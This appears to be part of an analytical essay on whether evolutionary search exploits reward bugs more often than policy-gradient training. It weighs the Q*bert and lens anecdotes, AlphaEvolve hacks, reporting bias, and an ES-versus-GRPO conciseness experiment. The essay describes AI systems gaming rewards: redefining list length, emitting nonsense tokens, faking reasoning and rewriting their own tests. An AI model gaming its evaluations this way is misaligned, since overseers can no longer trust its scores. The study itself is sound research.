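One run in three is so little data that the 95 percent confidence interval for the exploit rate runs from about 1 percent to 91 percent. The other kind of ES had no such score in three runs, but it could easily have the same underlying rate. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tested five other values of $\mu$, for a total of 18 canonical ES runs on Q\*bert, but they do not say how many of these used either bug.

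The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker still. Lehman and colleagues write that the exploit raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The earlier record came from other researchers' work, with other training settings. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained no reinforcement learning agents and based their remarks about differences in behavior on watching the agents play. (Gradient-trained agents have also reached high scores on Q\*bert.)

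At least two of those settings could matter as much as the optimizer. Researchers sometimes clip rewards in reinforcement learning, so that a large bonus counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not, and they attribute some of their agents' odd priorities to this choice. Their best Space Invaders agent hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared. The Alien agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then waited for enemies where they entered the game, although it couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out.

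They also let each episode continue across several lives. If the preprint had described the enemy-baiting trick correctly, the agent could not have learned it without this setting, because an episode that ended at the first death would have stopped before the later points. But if the game doesn't register the death, an agent limited to one life per episode could have learned the trick too.

On games other than Q\*bert, the problem was mostly that ES discovered too little. On Seaquest and Enduro, most ES runs settled on similar mediocre strategies. The Enduro agent kept its car in the middle of the road, accelerated, and occasionally bounced off the car in front. On Breakout, canonical ES found a reasonable strategy with only a few settings. The best agent tunneled through one side of the wall, much as reinforcement learning agents do, but lost quickly from some starting positions. Chrabaszcz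 and colleagues conclude that ES exploits the environment on some games and gets stuck on others. Their study proves that an evolution strategy can find a bug that people had missed for decades, but not that policy-gradient training, with the same settings and the same amount of play, would have found it less often.

### The lens more than 20 meters thick

Unlike the Q\*bert study, the lens story seems to compare an evolutionary optimizer with a non-evolutionary one working to the same specification. However, the engineers' publications support only part of the anecdote, in which evolution beat a conventional algorithm's designs by a factor of two.

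*Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) reproduces the specification, which came from a friendly contest at the 1990 International Lens Design Conference. Entrants had to arrange four lenses of ordinary glass, with a combined focal length of 100 millimeters, to minimize the average blur at three angles. The rules set a minimum thickness and stated that there was no upper limit on size. According to *MQUARTET.LEN*, a page from the optical software maker Lambda Research, the contest drew 44 designs, and the top five were essentially the same.

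Human experts therefore designed those rivals. They would normally have used design software, in which the designer chooses the starting arrangement and the program improves it locally, typically by a form of gradient descent (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005, *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*). Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, also combined evolution strategies with a local search routine from the same kind of software. The comparison was thus between a human expert and an evolution strategy, each aided by a conventional optimizer.

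Gagné and colleagues also report a smaller improvement than the anecdote does. Their best design had a blur of 0.00167 millimeters, 23 percent less than the 0.00218 millimeters of the best contest entry. The whole system was 23 meters long. All four engineers also co-wrote the Lehman paper, so the anecdote is inaccurate despite being first-hand.

Two other results from the same group suggest that evolution alone didn't cause the absurd size. Gagné and colleagues also tried a second evolution strategy, CMA-ES, which produced a design that would have ranked in the middle of the contest. They describe one of their two designs as an apparent rediscovery of what the human experts had submitted, and this must be the CMA-ES design, since the other was unlike any entry. Five years earlier, Beaulieu and colleagues had used a genetic algorithm that could not make any lens thicker than 250 millimeters.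 That cap was enough to prevent the absurd size, and the algorithm still beat the best contest entry by 23 percent on their measure.

It is debatable whether the 23-meter system is an exploit, since the organizers had explicitly waived any limit on size. The winning human design already included a lens more than 20 centimeters thick, twice the focal length. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992) presents a conventional solution to the problem, but it doesn't claim that its design is practical either, and it points out that the contest didn't require a practical design.

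Thibault and colleagues report a case that fits the definition better. The task was to design a real imaging system with strict limits on its dimensions, and human experts had spent about 40 hours on it. As designed, the evolved lens had roughly half the blur of theirs. The team simulated 20 builds of each design with ordinary manufacturing errors. The blur of the evolved lens grew by an average of 850 percent, compared with 300 percent for the human design, and the evolved lens lost its advantage. Its score had not included sensitivity to manufacturing errors, even though the lens would need to work once built.

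Both lens problems support part of the case that evolutionary search exploits more. A local optimizer stays near the arrangement that an expert chose, and the expert discards designs that look wrong. A wide search has neither restraint, so it can reach strange designs that score well. But the same is true of simulated annealing, which also searches widely and is not evolutionary. Neither comparison included policy-gradient training, and one or two designs per method are too few to establish a rate of exploitation.

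### Reward hacks in AlphaEvolve

More recent evidence comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves Python programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluation function scores each new program, and the search builds on the results. A single experiment can run for days and generate tens of thousands of programs.

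Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. Their paper, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure in these experiments. One participant found that a program had defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Another said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating." An automated critic in the interface checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started. The critic caught many problems, but new hacks still commonly appeared during the search.

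This study comes closer to a rate than the anecdotes do, because it has a denominator. Bäuerle and colleagues logged every experiment, along with its evaluation function and the programs that it produced. However, they analyzed the interviews for themes and did not count how many experiments contained a hack. The participants averaged about 209 experiments each. If only 2 percent of experiments produced a hack, independently of one another, the chance that a given participant would meet at least one would be

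$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{209} \approx 0.985 .$$

Nearly everyone could therefore have an exploit to report even if the rate were low. Lehman (2019) writes in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that reward hacking is familiar to most people who work with evolutionary algorithms, which could also be true at a low rate. "Frequent" and "common" do suggest a rate well above 2 percent for AlphaEvolve, but they could mean anything from a tenth of the experiments to most of them.

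The experiments weren't independent either. Participants often launched a short trial, found a loophole, changed the evaluation function and started again. So a problem whose evaluation function was hard to get right could produce a dozen experiments with hacks, while a well-specified problem might need only one long run. A count of hacks would have to group experiments by problem.

Even with an exact rate for AlphaEvolve, we could infer little about older evolutionary algorithms, because AlphaEvolve selects programs by evolution but uses a language model to mutate them. Ordinary genetic programming changes code at random, and it would almost never write a working list class that misreports its own length. A language model trained on large amounts of Python can do this in a single edit. Bäuerle and colleagues attribute the ingenuity of the hacks to these language-model mutations. Developers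 also commonly train such models with reinforcement learning, so some of the tendency to game an evaluation function may come from gradient training. To find out whether evolutionary selection or the language model is responsible for the hacks, researchers could keep the evaluation functions and the language model the same and replace the evolutionary selection with policy-gradient updates.

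## The case that evolutionary methods are over-reported

Evolutionary search could account for many of the exploits on a published list even if it doesn't exploit bugs unusually often. Researchers who use it might notice more of the exploits in their own work than other researchers do, talk about them more, or be easier for the person compiling the list to reach. These advantages multiply, so several small ones could make a large difference to the list.

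### An invented example in which the gap disappears

Let $s_f = d_f t_f c_f$ be the product of the detection, telling and inclusion probabilities, which is the share of a family's exploits that end up in a list. For evolutionary search ($E$) and policy-gradient training ($G$), the earlier formula for the ratio of exploit rates then becomes

$$\frac{r_E}{r_G} = \frac{L_E/N_E}{L_G/N_G}\cdot\frac{s_G}{s_E}.$$

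The first factor compares entries per run, and the second corrects for reporting. Evolution is over-reported relative to policy-gradient training whenever $s_E$ is larger than $s_G$. This condition doesn't depend on the exploit rates, so evolution could be over-reported and still exploit bugs more often.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Evolutionary search | Policy-gradient training |
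|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Detection probability | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Telling probability | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Inclusion probability | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Share of exploits that reach the list | 18% | 1.8% |
| Entries in the list | 30 | 30 |
| Entries per 10,000 runs | 30 | 3 |
| Exploits that occurred | 167 | 1,667 |
| Exploit rate | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Evolution seems to exploit bugs ten times as often as policy-gradient methods when measured by entries per run. But its exploits were also ten times as likely to reach the list, which accounts for the whole gap. The list is missing 137 evolutionary exploits and more than 1,600 policy-gradient ones. Smaller biases would produce the same gap if they all favored evolution, since an advantage of about 2.15 to 1 at each of the three stages multiplies to about ten.

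The two exploit rates come out equal only because the invented inputs happen to cancel, and changing one uncertain input could make either rate higher. If researchers noticed 90 percent of policy-gradient exploits instead of 30 percent, evolution would have three times the exploit rate of policy-gradient training. If they noticed only 10 percent, evolution would have a third of policy-gradient training's rate.

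Collecting more stories would not help much, because it would reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. With 30 entries for each family, and treating entries as independent, chance could throw off the ratio of entries by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction (a 95 percent interval). With 300 each, that factor would shrink to about 1.2. But suppose the ratios of runs, detection, telling and inclusion are each known only to within a factor of three. Their combined uncertainty would be roughly a factor of nine in either direction if the errors are independent, and a factor of 81 if they all point the same way.

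The model also assumes that every exploit in a family is equally likely to be reported, which is unrealistic. A creature that somersaults when it should jump makes a better story than a controller whose score is slightly inflated. Suppose researchers in both fields report 40 percent of their funny exploits and 2 percent of their dull ones. If half of evolutionary exploits and a tenth of policy-gradient exploits are funny, researchers would report 21 percent of the evolutionary exploits and 5.8 percent of the policy-gradient ones. Evolutionary exploits would then be over-reported by a factor of 3.6 relative to policy-gradient exploits, even though both fields report funny and dull exploits at the same rates. Since evolutionary researchers often evolve bodies as well as controllers, the exploits they find may well be funnier on average.

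Repeated exploits distort the comparison too. People who compile lists of exploits normally include each one once, whether it occurred in one run or five hundred. Teams that train on the same few environments will keep finding the same loopholes, so their later discoveries add nothing to the list, while teams that each build their own simulator will find different loopholes and add an entry for each. The number of entries therefore depends partly on how many different environments a field uses.

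### Is evolutionary computation a small field?

Before 2018, most of the evolutionary stories spread by word of mouth. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers told them in their research groups, at conferences and as comic relief during talks. Such stories survive more easily in a small community, where people keep meeting the same colleagues, and someone compiling a list can reach most of that community with a few emails. Both make the field's exploits more likely to be listed.

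However, a small field also has fewer runs in which exploits could happen. If a small field and a large one have the same number of entries, the small field has more entries per run, which suggests a higher exploit rate. Small size is thus an argument both for over-reporting and for a high rate, and which of these wins depends on how quickly stories become harder to find as a field grows. Suppose the inclusion probability is $c_f = kN_f^{-a}$, where $k$ is a constant and $a$ measures that difficulty. The expected number of entries is then

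$$L_f = k\,r_f\,d_f\,t_f\,N_f^{\,1-a}.$$

If two fields have equal numbers of entries and equal detection and telling probabilities, but one has ten times as many runs, their relative exploit rates depend on $a$. If $a = 0$, size has no effect on inclusion, and the smaller field must have ten times the exploit rate of the larger. If $a = 0.5$, it has about three times the rate. The two rates are equal only if $a = 1$, in which case a compiler would get the same number of stories from any field with a given exploit rate, whatever its size.

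For a journal article with limited space, $a$ may be close to 1. The organizers of the 2018 collection chose from 90 submissions. If a field ten times as large had sent them 900, they probably would not have published an article ten times as long. Victoria Krakovna's online list has no such limit, so $a$ is probably lower there.

All this assumes that evolutionary computation is a small field, which publication counts only partly support. For *A Note On The Popularity of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms in Different Fields*, Dao (2019) searched the Web of Science for journal articles from 2007 to 2017 and found 4,017 on genetic algorithms in engineering and 2,395 in computer science. An article can belong to several fields, so the total across Dao's 18 fields is between 4,017 and 11,725. *Exploring the Landscapes and Emerging Trends of Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues,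 2021) found 9,344 articles on reinforcement learning in the Science Citation Index from 1990 to 2020. Journals may therefore have published as many articles on genetic algorithms in about ten years as on reinforcement learning in about thirty.

Genetic algorithms are also only part of evolutionary computation. Abdeljaouad, Bahroun and Bechikh (2021), in *Evolutionary multi-objective optimisation*, reviewed 5,549 articles and book chapters from before June 2019 on evolutionary methods for problems with several competing objectives. *Mapping Literature Landscapes with Data-Driven Discovery* (2024) reports that one such method, MOEA/D, was the subject of nearly 800 publications in 2023, up from just over 100 ten years earlier.

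Conference paper counts suggest the opposite. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so counts of journal articles miss it. GECCO, the main conference on evolutionary computation, accepted 149 full papers in 2026, while ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted 5,357. ICLR covers all of machine learning, but if 3 percent of its papers used reinforcement learning, they would outnumber GECCO's full papers.

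The relative size of the two fields has also changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes "dramatic growth" in attention to reinforcement learning in the preceding years. Evolutionary projects may well have outnumbered reinforcement learning projects in the 1990s and 2000s, and the reverse is probably true now. This could explain much of the shift in Krakovna's list from evolutionary search to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had nine times as many projects from 2016 on as before, its entries could have risen from 3 to 26 without any change in how often its agents exploited bugs or how often people reported the exploits.

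The article counts are too uncertain to show which method has more entries per article in Krakovna's list. Her 30 reinforcement learning entries and the 9,344 articles give about 3.2 entries per thousand articles. Her 25 evolutionary entries give between 2.1 and 6.2 per thousand, depending on how much Dao's fields overlap. The evolutionary rate could therefore be anywhere from about a third lower to almost twice as high, before any correction for reporting. Even that range is too narrow, because the counts cover different periods, leave out most conference papers and, on the evolutionary side, include only genetic algorithms.

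The stories and the articles also come from different people. Many of the best-known exploits involve robots and simulated creatures, but Dao found only 57 articles on genetic algorithms in robotics, fewer than six a year. An engineer who used a genetic algorithm to schedule a factory was part of the larger field but probably not on a digital-evolution mailing list. If the engineer's program exploited a loophole in the scheduling rules, the people collecting stories had little chance of hearing about it. Dividing the mailing lists' stories by all articles on genetic algorithms would therefore make the exploit rate look too low. A fair calculation would count only projects in the community that the call for stories reached, and nobody has published that number.

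The number of papers is a poor substitute for the number of runs. One team might train a large network three times, while another might evolve small programs in hundreds of separate runs. The fields could differ much more in runs than in papers, and either field could have more runs.

### Three reasons that exploits went unpublished

Word of mouth mattered because few of these exploits appeared in print. Lehman and colleagues write that experienced researchers in digital evolution all know about such surprises, but that the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". This is an exaggeration, since they also cite a few published examples. They give three reasons why so few were published.

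The first is that surprise is subjective. Many scientists think that a researcher's astonishment doesn't belong in a scientific paper.

The second is that the surprising behavior usually had nothing to do with the research question, or got in its way. In one experiment, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored the objects almost completely. The program always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had just earned it a reward. The researchers fixed the problem by randomizing the order. In a paper about learning, that fix is a detail of the method, and the exploit is just a mistake made while developing it.

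The third reason is that papers conventionally present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and reviewers often punish authors who depart from this. According to the abstract of the journal version, researchers fix the bugs, change the experiments and collapse "one-off surprises" into a single data point. Some projects never produce a successful experiment. The physicists in a project on carbon structures ended the collaboration when an evolutionary search violated the laws of physics for the second time.

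An exploit could still be published if it answered someone's question. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The search almost immediately found near-perfect solutions. They applied forces so large that the numbers overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt then proposed that engineers use evolution deliberately to find bugs in software. According to Lehman and colleagues, others later recognized this as important early work in the new field of search-based software engineering.

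All three reasons make researchers less likely to report exploits found by evolutionary search, so on their own they suggest that the literature *under*-reports these exploits. For evolutionary exploits to be over-reported relative to those in reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning researchers must have been even less likely to report theirs, or something else must have made evolutionary researchers more likely to do so.

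There is little reason to think that reinforcement learning researchers reported a much smaller share of the exploits they found. Their surprise is just as subjective, and an exploit is just as much of a nuisance to a team that wants a robot to walk. Selective reporting is a problem in their field too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* points out that published results for the same baseline algorithm vary widely. One would expect such variation if some teams reported only their best runs, though it could have other causes.

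If anything, the second reason was probably weaker for reinforcement learning, because AI safety researchers worked largely in that field and were interested in exploits as findings about how objectives fail.

The call for anecdotes led evolutionary researchers to report more exploits, because its offer of co-authorship reversed the usual incentive not to report them. Reinforcement learning researchers got no such offer. This is the best evidence that exploits by evolutionary algorithms are over-reported, but it applies mainly to exploits from before 2018.

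### When reward hacking became a research topic

By 2026 the incentives in reinforcement learning had changed. A researcher who catches a language model gaming its reward can now make that the subject of a paper. Li and colleagues did so with the small model that gave up its working for the sake of brevity. There is enough of this work to fill a long survey by 23 researchers, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. It sorts exploits into four levels, depending on what the model takes advantage of:

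- superficial features of an answer, such as length or flattery;
- the reasoning behind an answer, which a model can fabricate if only the final result counts;
- the weaknesses of whatever judges the answer;
- the environment itself, for example when a model rewrites the tests for its own code.

When researchers set out to study exploits, the three reasons for not reporting them mostly disappear. Researchers don't have to write about being surprised, because they can simply report that the reward rose while the quality of the answers fell. The exploit is the research question, so describing it isn't a distraction. The convention of reporting only successes also matters much less, because the failed run is the one worth describing.

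A change in reporting can look like a change in behavior. In the invented example above, policy-gradient researchers reported 10 percent of the exploits they noticed. If that rose to 40 percent and nothing else changed, their 30 entries would become 120. A reader comparing the two lists could easily conclude that policy-gradient training had become four times as prone to exploits.

The survey also includes behavior that earlier compilers might not have thought worth listing. Padding answers because the reward favors length meets the definition of an exploit, since the model's designers would reject it. But it is much less entertaining than a robot walking up a wall, and the older lists consist mostly of entertaining cases. As researchers study duller exploits systematically, the number of known cases will grow even if the models stay the same.

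Wang and colleagues write that reward hacking had long been a "theoretical curiosity" in classical reinforcement learning. This understates the earlier evidence, because most of the 30 reinforcement learning entries in Krakovna's list describe things that agents actually did. But the description fits the idea that few people had thought such cases worth a paper.

The new incentives also apply somewhat to evolutionary search. Bäuerle and colleagues reported reward hacks in AlphaEvolve as an ordinary finding, not as part of a special collection of anecdotes. But most of the new work concerns language models trained with reinforcement learning, so a list compiled today might over-report exploits from policy-gradient training. The public copy of Krakovna's list predates most of this change.

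### How drug-safety analysts handle the same problem

Drug regulators work with similar data. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, but nobody files a report when a patient takes a drug and feels fine. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that such reports therefore can't yield a proper estimate of risk. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* adds that the number of reports also depends on factors such as media coverage, legal cases and public awareness, and that many side effects go unreported while others are reported several times.

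Analysts have responded by asking a more modest question. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the standard approach, which is to look at the mix of reports for each drug. Let $a$ be the number of reports that link the drug of interest to a particular side effect, and $b$ the number that link it to any other side effect. Let $c$ and $d$ be the same two numbers for all other drugs. The reporting odds ratio is

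$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/c}{b/d} = \frac{ad}{bc}.$$

If the ratio is well above one, the side effect makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports. A common rule is to investigate further if there are at least three reports and the entire 95 percent confidence interval is above one.

One could do the same with exploits. Suppose a list had 12 evolutionary entries about software bugs and 13 about bad scoring rules, while policy-gradient training had 6 and 24. (These numbers are also invented.) The odds ratio would be $12 \times 24 / (13 \times 6) \approx 3.7$, with a confidence interval from about 1.1 to 12, just enough to meet the rule. In terms of the selection model, it estimates

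$$\frac{r_{E,\text{bug}}/r_{E,\text{score}}}{r_{G,\text{bug}}/r_{G,\text{score}}}\cdot\frac{s_{E,\text{bug}}/s_{E,\text{score}}}{s_{G,\text{bug}}/s_{G,\text{score}}},$$

where the subscripts separate exploits of software bugs from exploits of scoring rules. The numbers of runs have dropped out, so the calculation needs no denominator. The second fraction drops out too if bugs have the same advantage over bad scoring rules in both fields. For instance, it doesn't matter if people are three times as likely to report a bug, as long as this holds for both.

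The result concerns only the mix of exploits, so the method can't determine which family exploits more. Even if evolution's exploits involve software bugs more often than policy-gradient exploits do, evolution might produce fewer exploits overall. If every policy-gradient exploit rate in the formula were ten times as high, the odds ratio would be the same.

Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these ratios to compare the safety of two drugs, because analysts would need to know how many people took each drug and how much under-reporting there was. Ideally, analysts would also show that both drugs had the same overall reporting rate. People who compare evolution and policy-gradient training by counting stories can't meet any of these conditions.

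Some reporting biases in drug safety have close parallels in the exploit lists. After cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that could cause severe muscle damage, was withdrawn, reports of the same damage increased for related drugs. Publicity about one exploit could likewise make researchers look for others and submit them. Drug safety analysts check for such effects by comparing reports from before and after the publicity, and by repeating their calculations without the reports that might be distorting the result. The recount of Krakovna's list without the entries from the 2018 collection was a check of the second type.

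Even with these precautions, reporting ratios don't measure risk. Cutroneo and colleagues describe several studies that found only weak to moderate correlations between reporting ratios and relative risks from clinical or epidemiological research. Regulators mainly use the ratios to decide which cases to examine more closely, but often nobody follows up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that the vast majority of the published signals it reviewed remained unverified, so each could be either a real side effect or a false alarm.

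Spontaneous reports work best for rare and distinctive events that a drug is very likely to have caused, such as a particular dangerous heart rhythm. They are much less useful for common events like cancer, which many people would have developed anyway. Exploit lists are likewise better evidence that an exploit is possible than of how often it happens. However, Cutroneo and colleagues say that analysts can sometimes estimate rates from spontaneous reports, for example when they have enough information about how many people use the drug.

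## The case that policy-gradient training exploits more

Evolutionary search may exploit bugs less often than policy-gradient training, contrary to its reputation. In 2025, a team that fine-tunes language models with evolution strategies (ES) reported that ES games its rewards less than reinforcement learning does. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of their paper, goes further and calls ES inherently less susceptible to reward hacking. Their evidence is one experiment that trained the same model on the same reward with both methods, a direct comparison that neither the Q\*bert study nor the anecdotes provide.

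### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, to answer questions more briefly. They paired each question with a very short correct answer $s$ and scored the model's answer $y$ by

$$R = -\,\lvert \mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s)\rvert ,$$

where len counts characters. A perfect score is zero, and every character too many or too few costs a point.

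The training set had two questions. One asked for 3 + 5, with the target "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the target "No". Given those premises the answer should be "Yes", but only the target's length affects the reward. The test set had eight other questions, including one asking for the capital of France, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each.

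The policy-gradient method was GRPO. In each of 1,000 iterations, both methods generated 30 answers per question (a population of 30 for ES and a group of 30 for GRPO). Qiu and colleagues repeated every setting four times with different random seeds.

GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the fine-tuned model gives an answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$ and the original gives it $q(y)$, then

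$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model gives more probability to answers that were improbable under the original. If the original model chooses between two answers with equal probability and the fine-tuned model chooses the first 90 percent of the time, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

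With the penalty, GRPO maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues tried $\beta = 0$ and ten values from 0.01 to 1. They ran ES without a penalty, at three noise sizes $\sigma$. The table shows the settings that reached an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in length and 0 is a miss of 2,000 characters. The figures are means and standard deviations across runs, excluding models that hacked the reward.

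| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Any hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, $\beta = 0$ | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0167$ | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0464$ | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

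GRPO sometimes produced short answers made up of nonsensical symbols when there was no penalty or a very weak one. ES reached similar rewards without ever doing this, and it was far more consistent from run to run.

A slightly stronger penalty stopped GRPO from hacking. At $\beta = 0.0167$, GRPO scored almost as well as the best ES setting and produced no nonsense. Qiu and colleagues reply that the right value of $\beta$ probably differs from problem to problem and takes an extensive search to find, which is a fair practical point in favor of ES. But since a penalty prevents the hacking, the result compares ES with *unpenalized* GRPO, and many teams would not train without a penalty.

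The table also shows that KL divergence does not reliably indicate hacking. The GRPO setting with the largest divergence had no hacks, while the runs without hacks at $\beta = 0$ stayed about as close to the original model as the better ES setting did.

### Nonsense that scores as well as the right answer

Unusually, this reward ignores an answer's content. "Paris" and "Qzxvb" earn the same perfect score for the capital of France, and any single character earns a perfect score for 3 + 5. Nonsense still counts as an exploit because the designers wanted short correct answers, but it earns no more than a correct answer of the right length.

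That differs from the Q\*bert bug, which scored dozens of times more than playing properly, so the reward strongly favors keeping the bug once an optimizer finds it. In the conciseness task, nonsense earns no more than "Paris", so the experiment mainly tests which short answers each method happens to reach first. A method that changes the model's answers less will tend to reach sensible ones. This also explains why such a small KL penalty worked. When two answers earn the same reward, even a slight preference for the more normal one decides between them.

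None of the models in the table had come near the maximum reward, either. An average reward of 0.919 means missing the target length by about 160 characters, and the targets were mostly single words or numbers. The most common ES answers were close to the right length, so a minority of long answers probably pulled the average down. Further training would have pushed those answers to be shorter too, and might have produced nonsense that did not appear within 1,000 iterations.

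### Averaging over perturbed models

Qiu and colleagues explain the difference by what each method maximizes. If $F(\theta)$ is the expected reward of a model with parameters $\theta$, ES maximizes

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\big],$$

the average over all the models that random noise could turn it into. An exploit that works only for a narrow range of parameters adds little to this average, because most of the perturbed models miss it.

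Suppose the intended behavior earns 10 points, and 0.1 percent of the perturbed models find an exploit worth 1,000. The average is

$$0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 1000 = 10.99 ,$$

so the exploit adds only about 1 point. Now take a population of 798 variants, as in the Q\*bert study. The chance that at least one of them finds the exploit is $1 - 0.999^{798}$, or about 55 percent. A genetic algorithm with elitism could then keep that individual. The explanation therefore applies to ES but not to algorithms that keep their best individual, which rules out many of the evolutionary systems in the anecdote collections.

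Even in ES, averaging discourages an exploit only while few perturbations trigger it. If training moved the parameters to a region where 5 percent of the variants triggered the same exploit and the rest behaved as intended, the average would be 59.5, nearly six times what the intended behavior earns. ES would therefore favor that region.

Averaging is a much better safeguard when an exploit scores only slightly higher than the intended behavior. If the exploit scored 12 points instead of 1,000, and variants that narrowly missed it scored nothing, more than 83 percent of variants would have to hit it before the average beat the intended behavior's 10. The conciseness task is even more favorable to averaging, since nonsense can at best score as well as a correct answer. So Qiu and colleagues tested their explanation on the kind of reward where it should work best.

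Their version of ES also changes the model only slightly after a single lucky find. It standardizes the rewards in each population, so if one of 30 variants earns 1,000 and the rest earn 10, the lucky one gets a weight of $\sqrt{29} \approx 5.4$. The update divides this weight by 30 and multiplies it by a learning rate of $\sigma/2$, so the model moves only about 9 percent of the way toward the lucky variant, which is often too little to reproduce the exploit.

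An equally exceptional answer in a GRPO group of 30 gets the same weight, but GRPO applies that weight to the answer itself, whether or not models with slightly different parameters would also give it.

Qiu and colleagues give a second explanation, the source of randomness. GRPO makes a random choice at every token (a word or part of a word), so a long answer offers many chances to sample one odd symbol that earns reward. ES draws its noise once, before the answer begins. The earlier argument about parameter noise reached the opposite conclusion, but the two can both be right, because randomness in the actions helps find exploits that take one unusual step, while randomness in the parameters favors those that take a consistent sequence of unusual steps. Which method finds more exploits would then depend on which kind the task contains.

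The way answers were generated during training may matter as much as either explanation. The ES variants always chose the most probable next token, whereas GRPO sampled its answers. A meaningless symbol with a probability of 1 percent could turn up in a GRPO group but not in an ES answer, unless the parameter noise made it the most probable token. Researchers could separate this effect from averaging by training ES with sampled answers and checking whether the nonsense appears. Qiu and colleagues' broader theory is that parameter noise smooths out a jagged reward, but they call this a hypothesis that still lacks direct evidence.

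### How policy gradients concentrate on what pays

Other experiments support half of the explanation, that policy-gradient training can make a model use an exploit nearly all the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports on language models trained with GRPO against a faulty automatic checker. On average over five runs, the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. Wrong answers rose from 56.2 to 97.8 percent of accepted answers. Each run sampled only 320 answers, but all five changed in the same direction.

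Hacking was already common when those runs began, so they show how fast GRPO amplifies an exploit but are weak evidence of how often it discovers one. They also didn't include ES, which might have produced the same result with the same checker, because an exploit that most answers already use should survive most perturbations.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compares ES with reinforcement learning, although on correct answers instead of exploits. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Reinforcement learning was usually better for a single answer, but ES matched it at about two answers and did better with more. With enough samples, even some of the original models beat the versions trained with reinforcement learning.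 Hayes and colleagues attribute this to policy gradients concentrating probability on a few well-rewarded answers, which makes other correct answers less likely.

Hayes and several co-authors also worked on the conciseness experiment, but a separate team found the same pattern. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models on grade-school mathematics and tested each on six tasks. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, GRPO scored below the original model at both 16 and 32 samples. ES scored higher than GRPO on average.

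If the highest-reward answer is an exploit, the same concentration should make GRPO use it almost every time. ES would produce more varied answers, which could include rare exploits as well as rare correct answers. Suppose an ES-trained model used an exploit in 5 percent of its answers. A batch of 32 answers would then contain at least one exploit about 81 percent of the time. ES could therefore produce fewer hacked answers than GRPO but have just as many runs in which a hack occurs.

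### No hacks in four runs

The absence of hacks under ES is less impressive once one counts the runs. If a method hacks in a share $p$ of its runs, the chance of seeing no hacks in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For four runs, $p_{\max}$ is about 53 percent. If ES hacked in half of all runs at a given setting, there would still be a 6 percent chance of seeing no hacks in four runs. Pooling the eight runs from the two ES settings in the table lowers the bound to 31 percent, if both settings have the same underlying rate. Lowering it to 5 percent would take 59 runs with no hacks.

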